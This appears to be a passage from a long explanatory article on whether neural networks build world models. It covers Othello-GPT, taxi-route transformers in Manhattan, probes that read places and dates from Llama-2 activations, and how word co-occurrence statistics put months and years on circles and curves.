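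This verdict depends on the later layers using the layout, which nobody has yet shown. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself uses tensor products or separate vectors for squares and colours, and they leave the connection with the network's mechanisms to future work. One could test whether the later layers use the layout by placing a disc halfway between the codes for two squares and seeing whether the network predicts moves as if the disc lay between them, or by removing the overlap between the codes for neighbouring squares while keeping every colour readable. If the predictions stayed the same without the overlap, the layout would be unused, and it would be more accurate to call the encoded board a table with 64 entries.

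## Is there one coherent world model or a patchwork of rules?

Describing Othello-GPT's encoded board as either a chart or a table assumes that the network uses a single record of the position. The network might instead use many narrow rules that each cover a few squares and usually agree. It would then contain neither a map nor a set of general statements, and the board that probes read from it would be little more than a by-product of the rules.

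### Rules inside Othello-GPT

In 2024, a group of student researchers concluded that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics". Melanie Mitchell describes their work in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. They found, for example, a neuron in the second layer that follows the rule

if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

This is a reasonable guess, because the opponent has just played A4 and may well have trapped the discs next to it. But the move may have trapped discs along some other line instead, in which case B4 can still be "mine". Another neuron follows the rule that B4 is empty if its token doesn't appear before A4 in the transcript. The students conjectured that the network computes who owns each disc by adding up many such rules, some of them contradictory, rather than by following a short general procedure.

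Mitchell thinks this would make the network more like Ptolemy's system of epicycles than like an orrery. Its predictions would be mostly accurate, but it couldn't easily be adapted to, say, a ten-by-ten board. That example seems a little unfair, since Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares and would fail there even with a perfect model of the ordinary board.

Singh, Wen and colleagues searched for rules systematically in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Each layer has 2,048 neurons, and each neuron computes a number from the residual stream and adds a multiple of a fixed direction back in. They tried to predict every neuron's number with a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the board with at most four questions on any path. Their tool can then find the neurons that fire when, for example, C1 is empty, D2 is "yours" and E3 is "mine".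 C1 is a legal move in that position because a disc placed there traps the one on D2.

In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Neurons that fit such rules are most common in the sixth and seventh layers, where the network computes which moves are legal. The earlier layers seem to compute the board state in a more distributed way.

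The researchers also switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern. For squares outside the middle of the board, this cut the probability of the matching move to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, the probability fell that far in only 8% of cases. So the neurons do roughly what the trees describe, but the network must have other ways of reaching the same predictions, because the probability of most matching moves didn't fall that far.

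### Rules as machinery

A network can have a world model and still contain many local rules. An ordinary Othello program also runs a long series of local checks along each line from each square. Othello-GPT would benefit from doing many such checks at once, because it has only eight layers to process up to sixty moves and so can't replay the game one move at a time.

The rules can also contradict each other without making the board contradictory. Suppose one rule pushes B4 towards "mine" with a strength of 3, and two others push it towards "yours" with a strength of 2 each. If they all write to the same direction in the residual stream, the result is

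3 − 2 − 2 = −1,

so B4 counts as "yours". Later layers read one number, and the disagreement is already settled.

The answer depends on whether the rules work through a shared record of the board. If they do, editing one square in that record should change every prediction that depends on it, different lists of moves that lead to the same board should produce the same predictions, and correcting errors in the record should remove mistakes from the predictions. In a patchwork, each prediction would have its own rules about the moves, so an edit would change some predictions but not others.

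Othello-GPT does well on the first of these, even when Li and colleagues edited its activations to represent boards that no legal game can reach. Separate rules, each fitted to familiar games, probably wouldn't agree so well on such boards.

### Different routes to the same state

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues designed tests for the second property. They argue that good next-move predictions can be very weak evidence of a world model. In their variant of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and getting four in a row doesn't end the game. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

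Their tests therefore look at longer continuations. For the compression test, they take two lists of moves that lead to the same state and sample 30 continuations from the network after the first list. The network passes only if it also gives every token of every continuation a probability above 1% after the second list. For the distinction test, they take two lists that lead to different states and check whether the network separates the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

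The Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1 for compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and for distinction it detected only 27% of the continuations that should separate two boards. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of each network's moves with other legal moves chosen at random, the first network still produced legal games 97% of the time, and the second only 5%.

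The students found their bag of heuristics in the same kind of network that passed these tests, so many narrow rules can evidently produce consistent behaviour. The championship network may well be a patchwork, though it was also trained on far fewer games, and Li and colleagues recovered the board from it less accurately with their probes.

### When Othello-GPT breaks the rules

Even the network trained on random games makes some illegal moves. Cao and colleagues divide these into three kinds: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping anything, and making a move that only the opponent could make. Their figure of 7.1% is the average cumulative chance, calculated from the network's own predictions, that it would have broken a rule by the 58th move, leaving out games in which it already had. When they sampled 1,000 whole games from the network, 11.5% contained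 an illegal move, or very roughly one first mistake in every 500 moves.

They then fed the network legal and illegal moves and probed the resulting activation vectors. A linear probe distinguished the two with 89% accuracy. Another probe, which also had to identify the kind of violation, was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. Each probe covered the whole board, so the network seems to encode legality partly in the same way across different squares. Separate rules could still produce this result if they all wrote to the same direction.

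Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how much the activation vector changes from one move to the next, and flags a move if the changes from that point on are unusually small compared with those before it. It scores an illegal move higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rises to about 75% with the best of eight sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation vector using a few directions from a large learned set.

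The scores are modest, and at the chosen threshold the basic detector flagged 37% of legal moves. The researchers haven't tested whether the network uses this information. But the results suggest that an illegal move disturbs the network's record in a general way, even though the network was trained only on legal games.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment uses a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on rides written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "N", "NE" and "E". One transformer learned from shortest routes, one from "noisy" shortest routes, computed after randomly altering the street lengths, and one from random walks.

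All three networks almost always predicted a legal next turn, and 97% of the routes that the first one produced were the shortest possible. Most of their scores on the new tests were much lower, although the random-walk network did almost perfectly on distinction:

| Trained on | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid rides, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
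| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Noisy shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

To create detours, the researchers gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced with another legal turn. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* incorrectly reported that performance "cratered" when they blocked 1% of the streets. Shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so about a third of rides would include at least one detour. The first network's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that it failed on most rides with a detour. The random-walk network's success rate barely changed.

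Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's rides. They kept the real intersections and added a real street whenever a ride followed one. When a ride took a turn that doesn't exist, they invented a street that let the ride continue for as long as possible. The map for the random-walk network had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct rides at the same rate as the network's errors, and got a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network didn't just have the right map and make occasional mistakes.

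This network was also the one that coped best with detours, which is odd if its map was so bad.

### Losing the place on a good map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk network. They averaged the network's activation vectors at each intersection, then compared new vectors with these averages. This identified the taxi's position at least nine times out of ten for 99.6% of intersections. Linear probes also correctly predicted where a turn would lead for 89% of legal turns at intersections left out of the probes' training.

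The network uses these codes to choose turns. When a taxi was one turn from its destination, Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the code for its position and added the code for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that leads to the destination from the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit.

The network's mistakes came mostly from losing track of the taxi's position. Its codes for more than 4,500 intersections lie mainly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap. When a ride has been long and the destination is still far away, which almost never happens in the training data, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens. The code for another intersection can then outweigh it, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This could also explain why random errors produced a better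 map in the control, since one wrong label in a correct ride does less damage than a ride that continues from the wrong place.

The low compression score has a similar explanation. In all 146 pairs of routes, the activations gave the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, including for the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors came later, during the continuations. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination, the score was 0.98 for the nearest destinations and 0.17 for the farthest. The test therefore partly measures how far the network can continue a route without making errors.

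When the researchers reinforced the true position after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, as expected if the errors come from localization. But the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so localization doesn't explain all the errors.

The same method reliably identified only 13% of intersections in one of the networks trained on shortest routes and 17% in the other. Vafa and colleagues seem to be right about those two networks but wrong about the one whose map they made famous.

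### Learning new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained network uses its supposed world model when it learns something new. They assigned 0 or 1 to Othello boards at random, trained networks further on a small sample, and examined the networks' predictions for other games. A network that relies on the board should make the same prediction for two games that reach the same board, and should tend to make different predictions for different boards.

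A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello had not improved either score. In a related experiment, a Mamba network, which has a different design, learned to output the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks tend to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike.

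This is weaker evidence against a coherent world model than it seems. The Manhattan network also gives similar codes to intersections with the same legal turns, but the codes still differ enough to identify nearly every intersection. Further training shows which information a network uses most readily, and the network may hold finer information that it doesn't learn to use from a small sample.

In their experiment with planets, a transformer learned to predict simulated orbits almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it to predict the force on each planet. They fitted a formula to its predictions for each of five sets of solar systems and got five different laws of gravity. None was Newton's, and in one the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass.

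*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so neighbouring positions started out with unrelated codes. Training recovered the layout of these positions only roughly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from the trained codes explained only 86% of its variation, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

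Liu and colleagues gave transformers continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. These networks learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When also restricted to the most recent positions, they developed representations of Newtonian forces. So a patchwork in one network is little evidence of what transformers can learn in general, and two networks can predict the same orbits using quite different models.

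### Contradictions that a map rules out

A list of statements can contain contradictions that a map can't. Vafa and colleagues give an example in which two rides start at corner P and head east for one block, but one ends at corner Q and the other at a different corner, R. If each corner has at most one street leading east, no map can contain both rides. A list can contain both, and so can a set of rules in which one rule applies when the destination is Q and another when it is R.

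Incoherent output is therefore stronger evidence against the map hypothesis than against its rivals. But it can also come from misreading a good map, as it often did in Manhattan. The pattern of errors helps distinguish these cases. If a map puts a corner in the wrong place, that corner's relations to all the others are wrong in a consistent way. If the errors at one corner vary from ride to ride, the network may have a list, a patchwork of rules, or a good map on which it sometimes loses track of its position. Correcting that position during the ride should help only in the last case.

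The internal representations of these networks rule out fewer contradictions than paper maps do. In Othello-GPT, "mine" and "yours" lie at opposite ends of one axis, so a square can't be strongly marked as both. Nothing similar prevents the network from representing an impossible combination of squares, such as the ones Li and colleagues edited in.

An activation vector in the Manhattan network can contain traces of several intersections at once, unlike a dot on a street map, which marks a single place. Beckmann and colleagues found that in about a quarter of the illegal turns on their test rides, the correct intersection had the strongest signal, but weaker signals from other intersections still caused the error.

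It is harder to say whether this network's map has a usable layout. Latitude and longitude can be read very accurately from the intersection codes, but the codes are grouped more by legal turns than by location, and Beckmann and colleagues don't show that the network uses the coordinates. They found a "goal compass", a pair of directions in the activations that encodes the bearing from the taxi to its destination. When they set it to a chosen bearing, the taxi headed that way. A table of bearings for every pair of intersections would need about 20 million entries, so the network more likely computes the bearings from some record of where the intersections are. If so, it uses its codes as a map in a way that nobody has yet shown for Othello-GPT.

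## How well can places and dates be read off a language model's activations?

Unlike the Manhattan network, which learned only from taxi rides, an ordinary language model learns from all kinds of text, much of which mentions places only in passing. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from such models.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" reports results from probes fitted to the activations of existing language models. These were Llama-2, a family of models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and the smaller Pythia models. Some probes predicted the locations of places in the world, the United States or New York City. Others predicted when historical figures died, when songs, films and books were released, and when *New York Times* headlines were published. The places on the world list range from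 Los Angeles to the Caspian Sea. Each has a Wikipedia article that people viewed at least 5,000 times in three years, so the models had a fair chance of having learned about it.

The researchers ran each name through a model and saved the activation vector at the name's last token, the first position where attention can combine "Los" with "Angeles".

### How a probe turns vectors into coordinates

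Let A be a table of activations, with a row for each name and a column for each number in the vector (8,192 columns for the largest Llama-2). Let Y be a table of the right answers, with a latitude and a longitude for each place, or a single date for each person or event. The probe is a table of weights W, and its estimates are AW. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights by ridge regression:

Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

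The first term is the total squared error on the training names. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without this penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could fit chance patterns in the training names. The expression on the right gives the best weights directly. Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

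Suppose a model's vectors had only three numbers, a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the fitted probe (with a constant added to each estimate) was

latitude = 40 + 4a₁ − 5a₂ + a₃,
longitude = 12 − 3a₁ + 7a₂ + 2a₃.

It might then produce these estimates for three cities:

| City | Vector | Estimate | True position | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0, −1) | 47° N, 4° E | 49° N, 2° E | about 270 km |
| Lyon | (2, 0, 1) | 49° N, 8° E | 46° N, 5° E | about 400 km |
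| Cairo | (0, 2, 1) | 31° N, 28° E | 30° N, 31° E | about 310 km |

On a world map, the probe's dots for Paris, Lyon and Cairo would all look about right. The probe correctly puts Cairo far south of the two French cities, but it puts Lyon north of Paris, when Lyon is actually to the south.

Real errors are often larger. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the study on the smallest Llama-2 and got almost the same scores. Half of the estimates missed by more than about 760 km, which is farther than Paris is from Marseille. The probe mostly doesn't shift neighbouring cities in the same direction, so its errors also distort their positions relative to each other. When Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the estimates and from the true positions, the remainders correlated at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. The probe is therefore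 good evidence about which country is north of which, but much weaker evidence about how cities are arranged within a country.

### Scores

Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probes on names they had left out of the fitting. They scored them by R², the share of the variation that the estimates explain: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. These are the results at a layer 60% of the way through each model:

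| Names | Number | Llama-2 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

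Accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The Pythia models did noticeably worse, perhaps because they were trained on much less text. Non-linear probes with 256 hidden neurons hardly improved on the linear ones, so a weighted sum of the activations recovers nearly everything the non-linear probes could find.

Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude barely changed the probes' scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name or writing it in capitals lowered them. For headlines, the probes did better using activations from a full stop added at the end than from the last word, which suggests that the model summarizes the sentence at the full stop.

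Some of the accuracy comes from the spelling of the names. About a quarter of the world names include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg predicted coordinates from short strings of letters alone and reached an R² of 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York. The language models are well above the first two figures. For New York, however, even the largest one is within the margin of error of what spelling gives, so its score is no evidence of a map of the city. (Fixed word vectors, which reflect only which words tend to appear together, also give rough coordinates for world places.)

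### How much of the map does the probe supply?

Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe could score well even if the model didn't represent space at all. If the model only had a separate direction for each country, the probe could learn to match the "in France" direction to the latitude of the middle of France. They therefore left out whole countries when fitting the probe.

Gurnee and Tegmark measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true position than it put the place itself. Random guessing gives a share of 0.5. For the largest model, the share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was missing from the probe's training data. For a missing New York borough, it rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to guessing. For a missing century of historical figures, it rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. The probe usually put a missing country in the right direction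 but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They concede that the model might instead have a hierarchy of regions that cut across national borders.

Probes also carried over fairly well between kinds of places, such as from cities to natural landmarks. They did worse between songs, films and books, where the share of closer items rose from 0.16 to 0.27.

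Barenholtz made the test harder by fitting the probes without whole continents and then testing them there, and the probes failed. On the smallest Llama-2, R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average every time. When the Americas were left out, half of the predicted longitudes there were wrong by more than 152°, nearly halfway around the globe. Longitude is a slightly unfair target because it jumps from 180° to −180° in the Pacific. Latitude has no such jump, yet when Europe was left out, the median latitude error was 34°, about the difference between Paris and Dakar. If the model had one north–south axis that worked everywhere, a probe fitted to the other continents should have done better.

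The country labels explain most of the probe's accuracy even in the ordinary test. Differences between countries account for 96% to 97% of the variation in coordinates. When Barenholtz replaced every estimate with the average estimate for its country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the differences among the probe's estimates within a country added more error than information.

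But the activations contain more than country labels. Barenholtz removed from them everything that a linear function of the country could predict and fitted new probes to the rest. These probes could no longer predict where in the world a place was, but they ordered places within countries better than the original probe did, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe seems to have made little use of this finer information because getting the country right reduces its error much more.

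The timeline of historical figures is coarser. The median error for year of death was 95 years, and within any single century the estimates hardly correlated with the true dates (0.12), even after the same removal. The order of the centuries seems real, since a missing century was placed roughly where it belonged. For recent works and headlines, the original study recovered much more precise dates.

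### Space and time neurons

To see whether the models use these directions, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons that read from or write to nearly the same direction as a probe. They found several whose activations track the location or date of many kinds of things. These neurons are stronger evidence than the probes because, unlike the probes, they weren't fitted to known coordinates.

The activation of one neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers fixed this activation at different values while the model completed sentences such as "[title] by [artist] was written in 19". In all three examples they show (a song, a film and a book), changing the activation could change the decade the model predicted.

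They also set individual neurons to zero and looked for the Wikipedia passages where this worsened the model's predictions most. For one space neuron, the passages were mostly about climate, such as the label for a tropical savanna. For another, the word being predicted was often "Europe", as in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. For the time neurons, the passages mostly involved titles of songs and albums.

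These neurons clearly affect the output, but a neuron that distinguishes tropical from temperate places would also correlate with latitude without encoding it as a coordinate. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) report in *More than Correlation* that interventions on spatial representations in two other models also changed those models' predictions.

### Newer models, a globe and the night sky

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, ran the same kind of probe on about a dozen families of models. The probe produced recognisable maps even from tiny models, and its accuracy rose with model size in many of the families.

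jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, reproduced the flat map on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. He then fitted a linear probe to the same places as points on a globe, with three coordinates each. The estimates were off by 535 miles (about 860 km) on average, measured straight through the Earth. This flatters the model a little, because he had left out about 7,000 places that it assigned to the wrong country. The same model can therefore yield an atlas or a globe, depending on which answers the experimenter trains the probe to give.

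Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested open models with around 100 billion weights for the positions of objects in the night sky. In all but one model, probes could predict the position of an object left out of the fitting. The best results explained 65–85% of the variation, with median errors of 12° to 21°, compared with typical errors of 90° for random guesses. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also checked that the sphere wasn't a by-product of a correlated flat arrangement.

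### Where decoding is uneven

Locations can be read off the activations more accurately for some parts of the world than for others. In the study by Godey and colleagues, errors were largest in Oceania, South Asia and South America and smallest around the latitudes of Europe and North America. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but those errors varied more from country to country, relative to their average. The study measured this variation with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

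The errors were somewhat smaller for countries whose names appear often in the training text, and unrelated to how many people live in a place. The test itself also leans towards the English-speaking world, because the place names come from English Wikipedia. (Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that Britain has far more railway stations on the list than any other country.)

Models' written answers are uneven too. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) tested models on a route-recovery task. They consistently did worse in Africa, South America and most of the rest of the Global South, and the gap between Africa and North America reached 50% for several models. A single worldwide score therefore mostly reflects performance on places that people write about in English.

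### Relations between places

If latitude is a weighted sum, the difference in latitude between two cities is the same weighted sum of the difference between their vectors. In the example above, Lyon minus Paris is (0, 0, 2), which the probe reads as 2° to the north. The same probe can therefore be used to tell which of two cities is farther north. Distance can't be computed as a weighted sum because it involves squares and a square root. Consistent with this, *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that linear probes failed to predict the distance and bearing between two places from their vectors, while non-linear probes did much better.

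A language model can encode latitudes in a form that a simple probe can read, yet hardly use them to work out which of two places is farther north. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3-8B for the latitudes of places and kept only the places it got right. A five-component linear probe recovered latitude from the model's activations with an R² above 0.8. But when asked which of two places had the higher latitude, the model was right only 56% of the time with the best of ten prompts, where guessing would give 50%. It reached about 75% when comparing birth and death years. Llama-3-8B is small by current standards, and larger models may well do better.

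Work on how models process "near" is only preliminary. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) took activations from sentences that place a British town "near" a city and inserted them into sentences that give a distance in miles. The effect was strongest at the number, in the early layers, and more diffuse at the words "miles from". This is some evidence about how the model processes a stated distance, but it shows little about whether the model represents the towns' relative positions.

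### A map, or a table with two columns?

Suppose a model stored a table in which each city has one entry for latitude and one for longitude. A linear probe would read it perfectly, and nearby cities would have similar entries. Whether the table works as a map depends on how later layers use the two numbers. They might use latitude to predict the climate and longitude to predict the time zone, but never combine them to work out what lies between two cities or which way to go. The neuron that mattered most for climate labels would fit such a table well.

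One way to tell a map from a list of cities is to ask about points that aren't on the list. *how does a blind model see the earth* (2025) describes giving models coordinates spread evenly over the globe and asking whether each point is land or water. The resulting pictures show continents, though a reader pointed out that many models fail to separate Madagascar from Africa. A list of cities alone isn't enough to answer these questions, but a list plus a rule such as "call it land if a listed city is close" could be enough to answer many of them, so the pictures are only moderate evidence for a map.

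In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea in a training experiment. They taught three models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from Airbnb listings, then tested them on locations they had seen and on parts of each city they had not. Models that received the coordinates as typed digits were best at recalling the descriptions they had seen. Models that received a continuous code, designed to reflect where places lie relative to each other, did better in the unseen areas. A string of digits can apparently work like a lookup key, which doesn't help with places that weren't in the training data. The experiment shows what models can learn with each kind of input, but it doesn't show which kind of record ordinary training produces.

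For ordinary models, a table of approximate coordinates explains the results at least as well as a map. An experimenter could test this by editing Lyon's vector until a probe places it in Sweden. If the model has a map and uses it, its answers about Lyon's neighbours, the direction from there to Paris and the cities on the way to Cairo should all change together. If only the latitude and longitude it states change, the table is the better description.

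Another test could borrow a method that Qin and colleagues used on family trees and other relations stated in a prompt. A model would read two short texts about invented towns. In the first, B is 50 km north of A and C is 10 km east of B. The second is the same except that B is 50 km south of A. Researchers would replace the activations for the last clause about C in the first text with those from the second, then ask the model whether C is north or south of A. If the model works out a position for each town as it reads, C's activations should carry its position from the second text, and the answer should be "south". If the activations record only that C is east of B, the answer should still be "north". With families, Qin and colleagues mostly got the result that corresponds to "north".

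## Why do text-trained models lay out months, years and cities geometrically?

When Gurnee and Tegmark published their maps and timelines, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted their results but not their conclusion. People mention Dallas and Austin in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes, so counting which words appear together is enough to work out roughly where these cities are. Marcus argued that such correlations are "no substitute for a map". He also quoted the computer scientist Ernie Davis, who noticed that the probe had put many North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis bet that a model wouldn't use those positions if asked how far one of these cities was from a correctly placed one.

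Marcus was right that much older methods can do something similar. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, used newspaper texts to score how similar the contexts of the 50 largest US cities were. They then placed similar cities close together, and these positions correlated with the real longitudes and latitudes. Such a layout gives only relative positions and, as Gatti (2022) notes in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, doesn't show which way is north. Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, later predicted the coordinates of cities from word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that reflect which words appear together.

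Barenholtz tried this on Gurnee and Tegmark's own lists. Averaging the word embeddings for the words in each name gave an R² of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for the smallest Llama-2. Part of the gap comes from names that several places or people share. When Barenholtz used embeddings with one vector for each Wikipedia article, R² rose to about 0.8 on both tasks. That was as good as the smallest Llama-2 on year of death, but half the places were still off by more than 2,400 km, over three times the typical error for Llama-2. (The comparison favours the article vectors a little, because a language model has to work out for itself which Springfield a name refers to.)

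So word counts contain much, but not all, of what the probes found. It is less obvious why these counts should produce a layout, since each one concerns only two words.

### From word counts to vectors

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, answer this with a mathematical theory of word embeddings. Let P_i be how often word i appears, and P_ij how often words i and j appear within 16 words of each other. If writers scattered words at random, P_ij would equal P_iP_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M measures the departure from this:

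M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j).

An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, 0.4 if they appear together 1.5 times as often, 1 if three times as often, and −2 if never.

Training adjusts the embeddings so that the dot product of two words' vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) comes close to their entry in M. Karkada and colleagues used the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia, so M has 625 million entries. Vectors with a few hundred numbers each can't reproduce all of them, so training has to find the best approximation.

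Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown which approximation it finds. An eigenvector of M is a pattern v, with one number for each word, that M only stretches:

Mv = λv.

The factor λ is the pattern's eigenvalue, and a large one means that the pattern accounts for a lot of M. Training keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues and gives each of them one dimension. Up to a rotation of the whole space, word i then has the coordinate

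√λ · v(i)

along that dimension, where v is scaled to length 1.

Karkada and colleagues then assume that the words in a group have positions on some hidden continuum, such as the time of year, and that M_ij depends only on the distance between the positions of i and j. If so, January and February should appear together about as often, relative to chance, as November and December, and in Wikipedia they do. They call this property translation symmetry, because shifting every month by the same amount leaves M unchanged.

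### Four seasons on a circle

Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its two neighbours and 0.1 with the opposite season:

| M | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right. Matrices of this kind always have waves as their eigenvectors, and here there are four:

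| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| Winter against summer | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Spring against autumn | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 |

The constant pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so it drops out when we subtract the average vector. Of the remaining patterns, the two with eigenvalue 0.9 matter most. After scaling, they put winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). The seasons therefore lie on a circle in order, a quarter-turn apart.

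The seasons lie on a circle because the two eigenvalues are equal, and they are equal because M gives winter and summer the same similarity as spring and autumn, 0.1. If the first eigenvalue were larger, the seasons would lie on an ellipse, with winter and summer farther apart than spring and autumn. M doesn't determine where on the circle winter goes or which way round the year runs, just as Louwerse and Zwaan couldn't tell from newspapers which way was north.

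The alternating pattern adds a third dimension. It raises winter and summer by 0.27 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers who found this shape in the months nicknamed it the "Pringle", after the crisp.

### Months, years and states

For the twelve months, let θ be a month's angle on the calendar, so that January is at 30° and April at 120°. The theory predicts the vector

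(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …).

The first two dimensions trace a circle once a year, the next two trace one twice a year, and so on. In Wikipedia, the similarity between two months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them, which makes each circle smaller than the one before. The first two dimensions therefore show a clean circle, and the finer waves appear only in later ones.

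Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the analysis on a smaller sample of Wikipedia. The average similarity at each distance accounted for 87% of the variation among individual pairs of months. On the first circle, neighbouring months were typically 31° apart; even spacing would put them 30° apart.

Years don't repeat in a cycle, so the predicted curve has two ends. From the earliest year to the latest, its first coordinate changes steadily, its second rises and falls once, and later ones oscillate faster. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) had already reported such a curve in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It passes through the model's representations of twentieth-century years in almost perfect order.

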